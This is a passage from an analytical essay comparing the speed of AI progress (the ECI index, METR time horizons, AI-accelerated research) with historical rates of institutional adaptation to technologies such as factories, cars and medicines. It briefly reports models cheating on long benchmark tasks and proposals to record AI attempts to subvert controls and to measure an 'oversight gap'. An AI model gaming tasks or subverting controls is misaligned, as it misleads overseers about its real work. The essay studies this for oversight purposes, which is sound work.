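The number α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. With α = 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88 percent, and a model one unit below it scores 27 percent. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together. On the published scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between them.

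Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Earlier kinds of model improved by 6 points a year. The trend line reaches 168 in mid-November 2026, with a 90 percent prediction range of about 164 to 174 for a new leading model. Globaia, using Epoch's data, reports that the record that month was 174. That is about five months ahead of the trend line, but one score at the edge of the range is weak evidence of a faster trend.

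METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses hours of human work instead. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers estimate how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, mostly by timing them, and then give the same tasks to a model. They fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the experts' time. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That figure measures the experts' time, and models usually finish much faster. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

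From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR estimates a faster doubling time since 2023, about 129 days, with a 95 percent range of 104 to 158 days.

Estimates of the longest time horizons are the least certain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks, and it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. Models also cheat, and Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on those long tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended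 tasks and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

Cost is another measure of speed. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Even if the best models stopped improving, falling costs would let more people afford what those models can already do.

| Measure | Recent speed | What a year of it means |
|---|---|---|
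| ECI | 14 points a year | 70 percent of the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 |
| Time horizon | Doubles every 129 days | Tasks about seven times as long |
| Cost of a given score | Falls 13-fold a year | A $1,000 job costs $77 |

### Steady or explosive?

The ECI has risen in roughly a straight line since late 2024, while time horizons have curved steeply upwards. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that these are essentially the same trend on different vertical axes. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same distance, time horizons also rise in roughly a straight line.

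Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks apart. Lewis points out that if capability is proportional to the time horizon, the step between them was larger than all earlier AI progress combined. On the ECI, the same step was 5 points. Neither scale is obviously correct, because nobody knows whether going from one-hour to two-hour tasks is as big an improvement as going from ten hours to twenty, or from ten to eleven.

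The ECI is less neutral than it looks. Its intervals depend on the assumption that the same curve, shifted or stretched, links capability to scores on every benchmark. Lewis also notes that test designers choose questions that distinguish current models from one another, so changes in the tests can look like changes in AI. The order of the models is more reliable than the distances between them, because a model that beats another across many tests is probably better.

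Estimates of acceleration also depend on the measure. Epoch AI found that progress on the ECI sped up by 90 percent starting in April 2024, but that progress in time horizons sped up by only 40 percent, starting that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. It found that progress had sped up on the ECI, time horizons and a mathematics index, but not on WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

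Several accelerating curves fitted about equally well, so the researchers could not tell which one best described the growth. The three measures that sped up also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress may be slower where success is harder to check. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

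### An institution chasing exponential growth

The opening section's toy calculation assumed that a technology's demands grow by a fixed number of points a year. Suppose instead that they grow exponentially, at rate g. If demand starts at D₀, then after t years it is

D(t) = D₀ × exp(gt).

Let an institution close its gap L at rate a, so that it adjusts faster when it is further behind. Demand adds gD to the gap each year and adjustment removes aL:

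dL/dt = gD − aL.

Now let p = L/D be the share of demand that the institution fails to meet. Since D itself grows at rate g,

dp/dt = g − (g + a)p.

The share stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which gives

p = g/(g + a).

The gap therefore settles at a constant share of demand, but its absolute size keeps growing at the same percentage rate as demand. In the moving-optimum model, by contrast, the optimum moves at a constant speed and the absolute lag stops growing.

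The table uses a = 0.69 per year, so the institution would halve its gap in a year if demand did not change. Demand starts at 100, and the share has already reached its steady value.

| Demand doubles every | Unmet share | Gap at start | Gap after three years | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 33 percent | 33 | 94 | 14 months |
| 1 year | 50 percent | 50 | 400 | 12 months |
| 4 months | 75 percent | 75 | 38,400 | 8 months |

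The last column shows how long ago demand was at the level the institution can meet today. Faster growth puts the institution *fewer* months behind, because each month contains more change. A regulator eight months behind a fast technology may be worse off than one fourteen months behind a slow one. Months are a good unit for comparing regulators that face the same product, but a poor one for comparing how well regulators cope with technologies that grow at different speeds.

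Whether the share of AI outputs that people check or the number they leave unchecked matters depends on the harm. Suppose a hospital system uses AI for 1,000 diagnoses a day and doctors properly check half of them. If use rises to 10,000 and doctors still check half, each patient faces the same risk as before. But suppose AI makes 1,000 changes a day to software that controls a power grid, inspectors check half of them, and each unchecked change has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a national blackout. The country can then expect a blackout about every 200 days. If the number of changes rises to 10,000 a day and inspectors still check half, it can expect one about every 20 days.

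This difference determines whether a safe speed exists. If institutions can cope as long as the unmet share stays below c, the formula gives a critical rate of growth:

g_c = a × c/(1 − c).

An institution that can tolerate leaving half of demand unmet can cope as long as g is no greater than a. But if it fails once the absolute gap passes a fixed size, it will eventually fail at any positive rate of growth. In the table's example, the gap would reach a limit of 1,000 points in about ten years if demand doubled every two years, and in 15 months if it doubled every four months. Slower growth would delay failure, but the institution would avoid it only if demand stopped growing in time or the institution adjusted faster.

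The formula optimistically assumes that a larger gap always produces a proportionally larger response. An agency with a fixed number of inspectors can't respond that way, so its unmet share would approach 100 percent. The choice of scale also matters. Under the formula, demand and safeguards stay a constant distance apart on a logarithmic chart, so an institution would appear to keep pace. A chart of the same data in ordinary units would show it falling further behind.

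### Capability or diffusion?

These calculations treat AI as a single growing demand on institutions, but a school has little to adjust to until its pupils use a new model, however high the model scores. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects depend mainly on its use and will therefore unfold over decades.

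"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes new AI methods from the products that use them, and those products from their adoption by people and organisations. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. In safety-critical work, progress is limited because failures are hard to predict. For example, the hospital software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already spotted the infection.

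Narayanan and Kapoor had also compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

Organisations can be slow to adapt even when safety is not the obstacle. Electric generators had little effect on measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from installing electric power in old buildings. The gains came after they rearranged factories around production lines, which also required new ways of training and managing workers.

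Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, which produces text or images. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent after three years, but they were much more expensive to try. And most people used AI so rarely that it took up 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

The small share of working hours in which people used AI shows how far it had spread by 2024, but not how fast it was spreading. Starting from 2 percent, AI use would pass half of all working hours in less than five years if it doubled every year, but would take more than eighteen years if it doubled every four.

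Later figures from software development show fast adoption of AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 47 percent of developers used AI tools daily, and a 2026 report that AI generates half of Google's new code. By September 2026, researchers at OpenAI were using coding *agents* (AI systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal) throughout the day, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

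This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that diffusion takes decades. It fits better with Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting delay, which apply less to software because programmers can easily test code and undo many mistakes. Their prediction about high-stakes work therefore remains plausible, and software adoption cannot test it. The Google figure may also overstate AI's contribution, because it measures the share of code, not of useful work.

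Better benchmark scores do not always make a model ready for a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. In November 2026, Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised models did badly on them. That fits the essay's view that benchmarks overstate practical usefulness, but it does not show how quickly people are adopting AI.

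### Harms that need only a few users

Adoption is the better measure of speed for harms that depend on widespread use, because slow adoption gives people time to respond. AI can't displace most translators until most of their clients use it, and it can't weaken a whole generation's writing until most schoolchildren rely on it.

Other harms need only one capable group. If a model could help design a dangerous pathogen, it would matter little that most laboratories had never used it. The same is true of some cyberattacks. For these harms, capability and cost are better measures than how widely AI is used. If costs fell 13-fold each year, an attack that needs $1 million of computing today would need about $77,000 after one year and $5,900 after two.

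The limits that slow hospitals hardly affect attackers, who don't need regulatory approval or reliable tools. A system that succeeds in one attempt out of ten is useless for prescribing drugs, but an attacker who uses it for 50 independent break-in attempts has a 99.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Slow diffusion can increase the danger if it mainly delays defenders. A program that finds security flaws helps a hospital only after the hospital adopts it and repairs its systems, but an attacker needs to find just one unrepaired flaw. Chan and colleagues therefore consider it a key question whether defenders can deploy such tools before harmful uses spread.

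Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress in AI methods is not directly relevant. This argument is reasonable for harms that build up through mass use, but less convincing for harms that a few deployments can cause.

### AI research that speeds itself up

A few companies can also speed up AI progress by using AI in their own research. This does not require widespread adoption, and the companies already employ people who know how to use the tools.

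The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, interviewing employees and examining internal data. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

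The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the ECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

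The size of a speedup also depends on the unit. If the time horizon grows sevenfold for every 14 points on the ECI, then doubling the speed from 14 to 28 points a year would raise the horizon's annual growth from sevenfold to 49-fold.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of computing power and software efficiency, so their growth rates add. Call these rates c and m. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve x times as fast, where

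c + xm = 2(c + m), so x = 2 + c/m.

If computing power keeps contributing at its old rate, doubling the overall speed of AI progress requires software to improve three times as fast, assuming the two used to contribute equally. If software contributed twice as much as computing power, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Software progress also requires experiments, which use computing power. Cotra assumes that when the computing power for experiments is fixed, progress depends on the square root of researchers' labour. Making software improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain in productivity, which is close, but people may misjudge how productive they are.

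Direct tests show smaller or less even gains. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models, released four months apart, and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. People using the newer model achieved in about 4.4 hours what those using the older one achieved in eight. This 1.8-fold speed-up comes from a pilot with one task, and it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI.

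Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI complete, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks that involve running finished models. Research may slow down at whichever step agents do worst, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments.

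*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with benchmark forecasts. An extrapolation from the ECI implies that the best models can complete 26.7-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes. Part of the difference comes from comparing different models, and matching the models reduces it to 33-fold. Impossible tasks may explain some of the rest. If a fifth of the tasks in daily work can't be done as requested, even a perfect system could barely reach 80 percent. Still, a difference this large is a good reason not to treat benchmark horizons as forecasts of what agents can do at work.

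If AI progress doubled in speed while institutions adjusted at the same rate as before, an unmet share of one half would rise to two-thirds. It would stay at one half if institutions also became twice as fast. Chan and colleagues warn that institutions may not speed up along with AI, but add that rapid progress could attract political attention and that better AI forecasts could help people prepare.

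They propose measuring the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it receives. If agents make 1,000 changes a week that need review and people properly review 700, the gap is 300. A company with enough reviewers may still have a large gap if it skips reviews to save time or money.

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how researchers spend their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and what agents have permission to do. They also recommend that companies record attempts by AI systems to subvert controls, and compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up other work. A more demanding check would be to re-examine past work for errors that reviewers missed. To measure automation itself, companies could report staff numbers, the distribution of computing power, and the share of their research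 budget spent on capital instead of labour.

OpenAI already publishes some of this. Its November update covers agent use and its cost relative to labour, researchers' time, lines of code, experiments and an internal version of the ECI. These figures measure how much work agents do more than how well people check it. For data that companies consider too sensitive to publish, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps release only industry-wide totals. Officials could then see the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted, without giving it to rival developers.

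## How quickly have institutions adapted to past technologies?

Legislatures, regulators and labour markets have taken anywhere from a few weeks to more than 80 years to respond to new technologies. Part of that range reflects real differences between institutions, and part depends on which dates a historian chooses to mark the start and end of each response.

### Where to start and stop the clock

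Chemists developed CFCs in 1928, and manufacturers later put the gases in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, two scientists warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed to cut production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The agreement came 59 years after the invention but only 13 years after the warning. Counting from the warning is a fairer measure of how fast governments acted, since they had no earlier warning to act on, but it leaves out most of the time during which the gases were accumulating.

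A third way to measure how quickly institutions adapted is to count from when a technology came into wide use. Legislators have little reason to write rules for a machine that few people own, so for cars it may make more sense to start in 1908, when Ford launched the Model T, than in 1885, when Karl Benz built his first car.

The end date of the lag is harder to choose than the start date, because it depends on which response counts as adequate. The British Parliament passed its first law to protect cotton-mill apprentices in 1802 but left enforcement to visitors appointed by local magistrates. The Factory Act of 1833 created professional inspectors. Counting from Richard Arkwright's first water-powered mill in 1771, the lag is 31 years if the 1802 law was adequate and 62 years if only the 1833 act was.

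A law may also come late in the process of adapting. By the time the US Congress required federal safety standards for cars in 1966, deaths per mile driven had fallen by about three-quarters since 1921, helped by better roads, driver licensing and traffic signals. But people drove so much more that annual deaths rose from about 13,000 to about 50,000. As with the unchecked AI outputs in the previous section, whether the country was catching up or falling behind depends on the measure used.

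The choice of cases can distort the answer even more. Suppose that 100 technologies each cause some harm, and that institutions fix 90 of the problems after two years and the other ten after 50. The average response takes 6.8 years. But people remember the ten scandals, and a historian who studies only those will report an average of 50 years. Leaving out unsolved problems creates the opposite bias. A problem that began ten years ago has a response time only if someone has already solved it, so recent responses look faster than they are.

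### Eight cases

The table gives two lags where possible. Most of the end dates mark a national law with some means of enforcement, and several could shift by decades under a different standard of adequacy. The dates for the introduction and end of white phosphorus matches and radium paint come from The Roots of Progress, which could not find exactly when manufacturers stopped using the paint.

| Technology | Introduced | Harm recognised | Response | Years from introduction | Years from harm |
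|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton mills, Britain | 1771 | 1784, fever at a Lancashire mill | 1833, factory inspectors | 62 | 49 |
| White phosphorus matches | 1830 | 1845, medical report on jaw disease | 1912, bans widespread | 82 | 67 |
| Cars, United States | 1885 | 1899, first pedestrian death | 1966, federal safety standards | 81 | 67 |
| Aeroplanes, United States | 1903 | 1908, first passenger death | 1926, federal licensing and inspection | 23 | 18 |
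| Radium paint, United States | About 1914 | 1925, medical report on dial painters | 1960 to 1970, phased out | 46 to 56 | 35 to 45 |
| Medicines, United States | 1937, a liquid form of sulfanilamide | 1937, mass poisoning | 1938, proof of safety before sale | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Nuclear power, United States | 1957, first full-scale plant | Before the first plant | 1954, licensing of private reactors | 3 years before | Not applicable |
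| Social media, European Union | 2004, Facebook | Disputed | 2022, Digital Services Act | 18 | Disputed |

These cases are famous ones rather than a random sample, so they can't establish a typical response time. They do show that ignorance explains only part of the delay. Finland banned white phosphorus matches in 1872, 40 years before the United States imposed a prohibitive tax on them, and safer matches had been on sale since the 1850s. Ogburn similarly measured the American delay in adopting workers' compensation against the German law.

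Aircraft and cars were both new in the early twentieth century, but Congress regulated aircraft 40 years before it required safety standards for cars. Aircraft manufacturers wanted federal rules because crashes frightened away passengers. Crashes did not frighten away car buyers, and for decades most people blamed accidents on drivers rather than vehicle design. Although cars did much more harm, carmakers faced much less pressure to reduce it.

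The United States had a law governing nuclear power three years before its first full-scale plant opened, but that law may have settled little. The same commission both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. Someone who thinks safety required an independent regulator would therefore say that institutions took 17 years from the plant's opening to adapt.

### Long waits and short bursts

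Members of the US Congress introduced bills for a general food and drug law from 1879 onwards, but none passed until 1906. That law banned false labels but did not require manufacturers to test their products. In 1937 a company dissolved the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. Congress required proof of safety the next year. Little changed after that until 1962, when Congress also required proof that a medicine worked, less than a year after doctors had linked the sedative thalidomide to severe birth defects, mostly in Europe.

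Both of the quick laws drew on work that was under way before the disasters won them enough votes to pass. A bill to replace the 1906 law had been before Congress since 1933, and a Senate committee had been investigating drug companies since 1959.

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described this pattern in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Politicians can attend to only a few issues at once, so they leave the rest to small groups of officials, committee members and industry representatives, who mostly agree with one another and make small changes. If critics bring an issue before other people, such as judges or a different committee, the group may lose control and policy may change quickly. Baumgartner and Jones traced this in American nuclear power policy, which a like-minded group of officials and companies ran in the 1950s. The group lost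 control once opponents took their case to the courts, the states and other parts of Congress.

An average speed is therefore a poor guide to what an institution will do. Suppose a legislature typically ignores a problem for 30 years and then passes a law in one. Doubling the speed of lawmaking would save six months, while halving the wait would save 15 years. The average lag of 31 years also doesn't show that nothing happens for most of that time and that many kinds of change are possible in the short period when the legislature acts.

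Governments have moved fastest in emergencies:

| Emergency | Response | Time taken | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers fails, 15 September 2008 | Congress authorises $700 billion to rescue banks | 18 days | A Treasury contingency plan from that spring |
| US declares a Covid-19 emergency, 13 March 2020 | Congress passes relief of about $2.2 trillion | 14 days | Unemployment insurance and a tax agency that could send payments |
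| Scientists publish the genome of the Covid-19 virus, January 2020 | Britain authorises the first fully tested vaccine | Under 11 months | Years of research on mRNA and other coronaviruses |
| Japan attacks Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941 | American carmakers stop building civilian cars | About 2 months | Factories already at work on military orders |

Before Covid-19, the fastest-developed new vaccine was the one for mumps, which took about four years in the 1960s. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. Institutions can evidently adapt much faster than they usually do.

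In each emergency, the danger was sudden and obvious to almost everyone, including the people with the power to act. Those people largely agreed on what they wanted, such as solvent banks or more aircraft, and they had effective tools and could borrow to pay for them. Effective tools also existed for dealing with white phosphorus, but the other conditions were missing. It injured a small number of poor workers over many years, and the people who could have stopped it had other concerns.

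Paying out money quickly made fraud easier, and the US Government Accountability Office later estimated that between $100 billion and $135 billion of pandemic unemployment payments went to fraud. Emergency action also consisted mostly of spending money and giving orders, which governments can do faster than other kinds of adaptation. Congress rescued the banks in 18 days but took until July 2010 to change the rules that had let them become fragile, and regulators spent several more years writing the details.

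### New technologies spread faster than they used to

How quickly a technology reaches a country affects how long its institutions have to prepare. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

Records rarely show when a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew. Use rises steeply just after adoption and then more slowly, so a country where use is still climbing steeply probably adopted late. An earlier version of the paper (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) illustrated this with steam and motor ships, dating their invention to an American patent of 1788. The curves implied adoption in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The method often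 fails, and the economists discarded nearly a third of their estimates because they implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented.

The remaining estimates show a strong trend toward faster adoption. The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in the average country shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later the technology was invented, a rate of 43 years per century. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers.

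In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and estimated an average lag of 41 years. The lag was more than 70 years for railways, 39 for cars, six for the internet and two for 4G mobile networks.

The most recent figures exaggerate the acceleration. Fink and colleagues date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, but solar power from a laboratory cell of 1954, which gives solar a lag of 56 years. They also count people within reach of a mobile network, even if those people don't use it. Their data end in 2023, so they could not have found a 4G lag longer than 14 years. They find that lags have fallen about six times as fast for inventions since 1990 as for earlier ones, but the later group contains only three generations of mobile network.

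The evidence for the longer trend is stronger, because most countries have had time to adopt the telephone or the car. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito similarly report in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries caught up with one another three times as fast in adopting technologies developed since 1925 as in adopting older ones.

When a technology first arrives in a country, adjustment has only begun. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) found that the gap between when rich and poor countries adopted technologies had narrowed, but the gap in how much they used them had widened. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the average technology about half as intensively as advanced economies do, although they use 4G more intensively.

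Firms and households now take up new technologies more quickly, which is itself a kind of adaptation, but this faster diffusion gives courts and regulators less time to act before a technology is in wide use. A government that took 40 years to regulate an invention of 1830 may have finished before most countries had adopted it, but 40 years would be far too long for the internet.

### When the users set the pace

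The factory owners who were slow to benefit from electricity were adapting to it at a speed they chose themselves.

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how American factories switched to electric power. Before the switch, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. An American factory first ran machinery on electricity in about 1883, but owners initially just replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Eventually they put a motor on every machine, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work.

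Steam still supplied about 80 percent of the power for machinery in 1900. Electric motors supplied just over half in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that for about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output grew less than 1 percent a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. From 1919 to 1929 the gap was more than 5 percent a year, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

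David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked and would have been unprofitable to replace early. Changes in the prices of electricity and labour also contributed to the surge. Electricity prices fell sharply after about 1914, as regional utilities grew and were freed from control by town governments. The end of mass immigration from Europe made labour more expensive, which gave owners more reason to use it efficiently.

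Electrification transformed manufacturing, but each owner could wait until a building wore out. A large change is easier to absorb when the people affected control its timing. The main harm from the delay was that owners and consumers got productivity gains later than they could have. In the match factories, by contrast, the technology was already in use, and delay meant more injuries. Both kinds of lag appear in arguments about slow institutions, and they are easy to confuse when "the lag" is given as a single figure.

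### Half a century of stagnant wages

Workers in early industrial Britain had much less control over the pace of change. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) finds that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Allen named the period when wages nearly stagnated after Friedrich Engels, who described it in 1845.

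| Period | Growth due to technology and efficiency | Growth due to more capital per worker | Growth of real wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 to 1800 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 1800 to 1830 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 1830 to 1860 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| 1860 to 1900 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 1.61 |

The figures are percentages per year, and the two middle columns show contributions to growth in output per worker. The speed of technical change alone can't explain why wages stopped growing after 1800. They stopped when technical progress sped up, which fits the rate claim, but progress was faster still after 1830, and wages rose.

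Allen's explanation is that the new technology required factories, machines and cities, and there was not yet enough capital to build them. Because capital was scarce, its owners earned more, and profits rose from about 20 percent of national income to over 40 percent. The owners invested part of those profits, and once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages grew along with output.

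In this account, the outcome for workers depended on how fast technology changed relative to how fast capital accumulated. Polanyi made a similar argument about enclosure and concluded that slowing the change would help. That conclusion is harder to draw here, because the profits that funded the adjustment came from the technology. Slower progress would probably also have reduced profits and slowed investment, so the pause might have been milder but no shorter.

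Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain and kept food expensive until 1846. The economic historian Gregory Clark doubts that there was a pause at all, because he estimates that workers' incomes rose faster than output per head. Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing, and his own model reproduces the stagnation without wars or tariffs. Still, Britain industrialised only once, and there is no similar country that industrialised at half the speed to compare it with.

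### When places recover and workers do not

Economists can make better comparisons with a more recent shock, the growth of imports from China, because it hit some American towns much harder than others. Cheap imports, like new technologies, can make a local industry obsolete within a few years. In 1991 China accounted for 3.1 percent of the world's exports of manufactured goods, and by 2015 its share had reached 17.6 percent. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compared areas that had made the same kinds of goods as China with areas that had not.

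The surge levelled off in about 2010, but the damage was still there in 2019. The economists estimate that import competition had reduced the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, more than half of the total fall. Few of the workers who lost manufacturing jobs found other work locally, and about 86 percent of the loss showed up as a lower overall employment rate. Only immigrants and native-born people aged 25 to 39 moved away in noticeable numbers.

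*Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) later used records that follow individual workers. Employment in the exposed areas more than recovered after 2010, although the share of people with jobs stayed low. The new jobs were mostly outside manufacturing and went largely to young adults and to immigrants in their first American job. The former factory workers mostly stayed where they were and never fully recovered their lost earnings. The paper calls the adjustment of places "generational" because many of the people who filled the new jobs had been too young to work when the shock arrived.

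Measuring only how institutions adapt can be misleading, because a local labour market can recover within about a decade while most of the people hurt by its decline do not.

It also suggests how speed could matter. Suppose an industry has 40,000 workers, evenly spread over 40-year careers, so that about 1,000 retire each year. If the industry cuts 20,000 jobs evenly over 20 years, it can stop hiring and nobody has to lose a job. If it makes the same cut in five years, only 5,000 workers retire in that time and 15,000 must find other work. The slower cut lets a new generation make the adjustment by choosing different careers.

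The evidence that slower decline spares workers is weaker than this arithmetic implies. Autor and colleagues found that in coal-mining areas, where employment began to fall in 1980, employment rates were still low more than a quarter of a century later. Places that suffered most in the 2008 recession also had lower employment ten years after it ended. The long decline and the sudden slump both left lasting damage, though the effects of Chinese competition were larger. The study did not compare areas that lost the same share of jobs at different speeds, so it can't separate the effect of how fast jobs were lost from the effect of how many were lost.

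The evidence on US trade with China does support the claim that institutions adapt more slowly than the economy changes. Areas that started with fewer graduates and a narrower range of industries were harmed more. The economists thought existing policies had failed to protect workers, even though the trade benefited the United States as a whole.

### Do societies get better at adapting?

The writer Alvin Toffler thought people would find it harder and harder to keep up with change. In 1965 he coined the term "future shock" for "the dizzying disorientation brought on by the premature arrival of the future", and in 1970 he published a bestseller with that title. Fortune's *Accelerating to the future* (2013) says that his wife Heidi worked on the book with him, and that it holds up well decades later, including its claim that change keeps speeding up.

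In *The Case against Future Shock*, Kleiner presents the view that change may be getting faster while its effect on human culture has stayed about the same since at least the Industrial Revolution. Getting a new phone every two years is rapid change, but it may disrupt a person's life less than moving from a farm to a cotton mill did.

Jason Crawford goes further in his essay for The Roots of Progress, arguing that societies have become better at adapting even relative to the pace of change, helped by modern communication, transport and industry. Ireland lost about a quarter of its population to death and emigration because of potato blight in the 1840s, and he doubts that any recent event has done comparable damage in a developed country. The world coped better with Covid-19 than with influenza in 1918. Governments took more than 80 years to ban white phosphorus widely, but radium paint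 disappeared within 56 years.

Crawford says he thought of these examples off the top of his head and may be affected by confirmation bias. Several concern natural disasters, where the main change may be that countries became richer. He also compares the internet with the printing press, which he links to more than a century of religious war. That comparison is premature, as he partly recognises, because the internet has been in wide use for only about 30 years.

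The match and paint cases allow a rough test of Crawford's stronger claim. Radium paint came 84 years after white phosphorus matches, and the response to it took 26 to 36 fewer years, depending on when the paint disappeared. That is a reduction of 3.1 to 4.3 years per decade. Comin and Hobijn found that adoption lags shortened by 4.3 years per decade over the same two centuries, so the response sped up no more than the spread of technology did. Two hazards can't establish a trend, but Crawford's example does not show adaptation gaining on change.

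The full table supports his view only modestly. The three longest lags belong to technologies from before 1900. But aeroplanes, which arrived a century before Facebook, had a federal regulator after 23 years, while Europe passed a general law on online platforms 18 years after Facebook's launch and applied it in full after 20. The lag was only three to five years shorter a century later. Whether the harm was visible and whether the industry wanted rules seem to have mattered at least as much as when the technology arrived.

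Toffler also expected people to become disoriented and less able to deal with their surroundings. Faster bans on dangerous paint do not show that he was wrong about this. The factory workers in the China studies are closer to what he had in mind, although their problem was lost income more than disorientation.

The medicines case better supports a narrower version of Crawford's argument. Congress passed its first general drug law 27 years after a member first proposed one. Once an agency existed, with inspectors who could trace a poisonous batch and staff who could explain what the law lacked, the next two disasters each led to a new law within a year. In 1960 and 1961, a reviewer at the agency also refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence, which spared most American families from the drug. Earlier failures had led to the hiring of people whose job was to notice new ones, which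 helps most when a new danger resembles an old one. No comparable agency existed when social media appeared.

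## How quickly are institutions adapting to AI?

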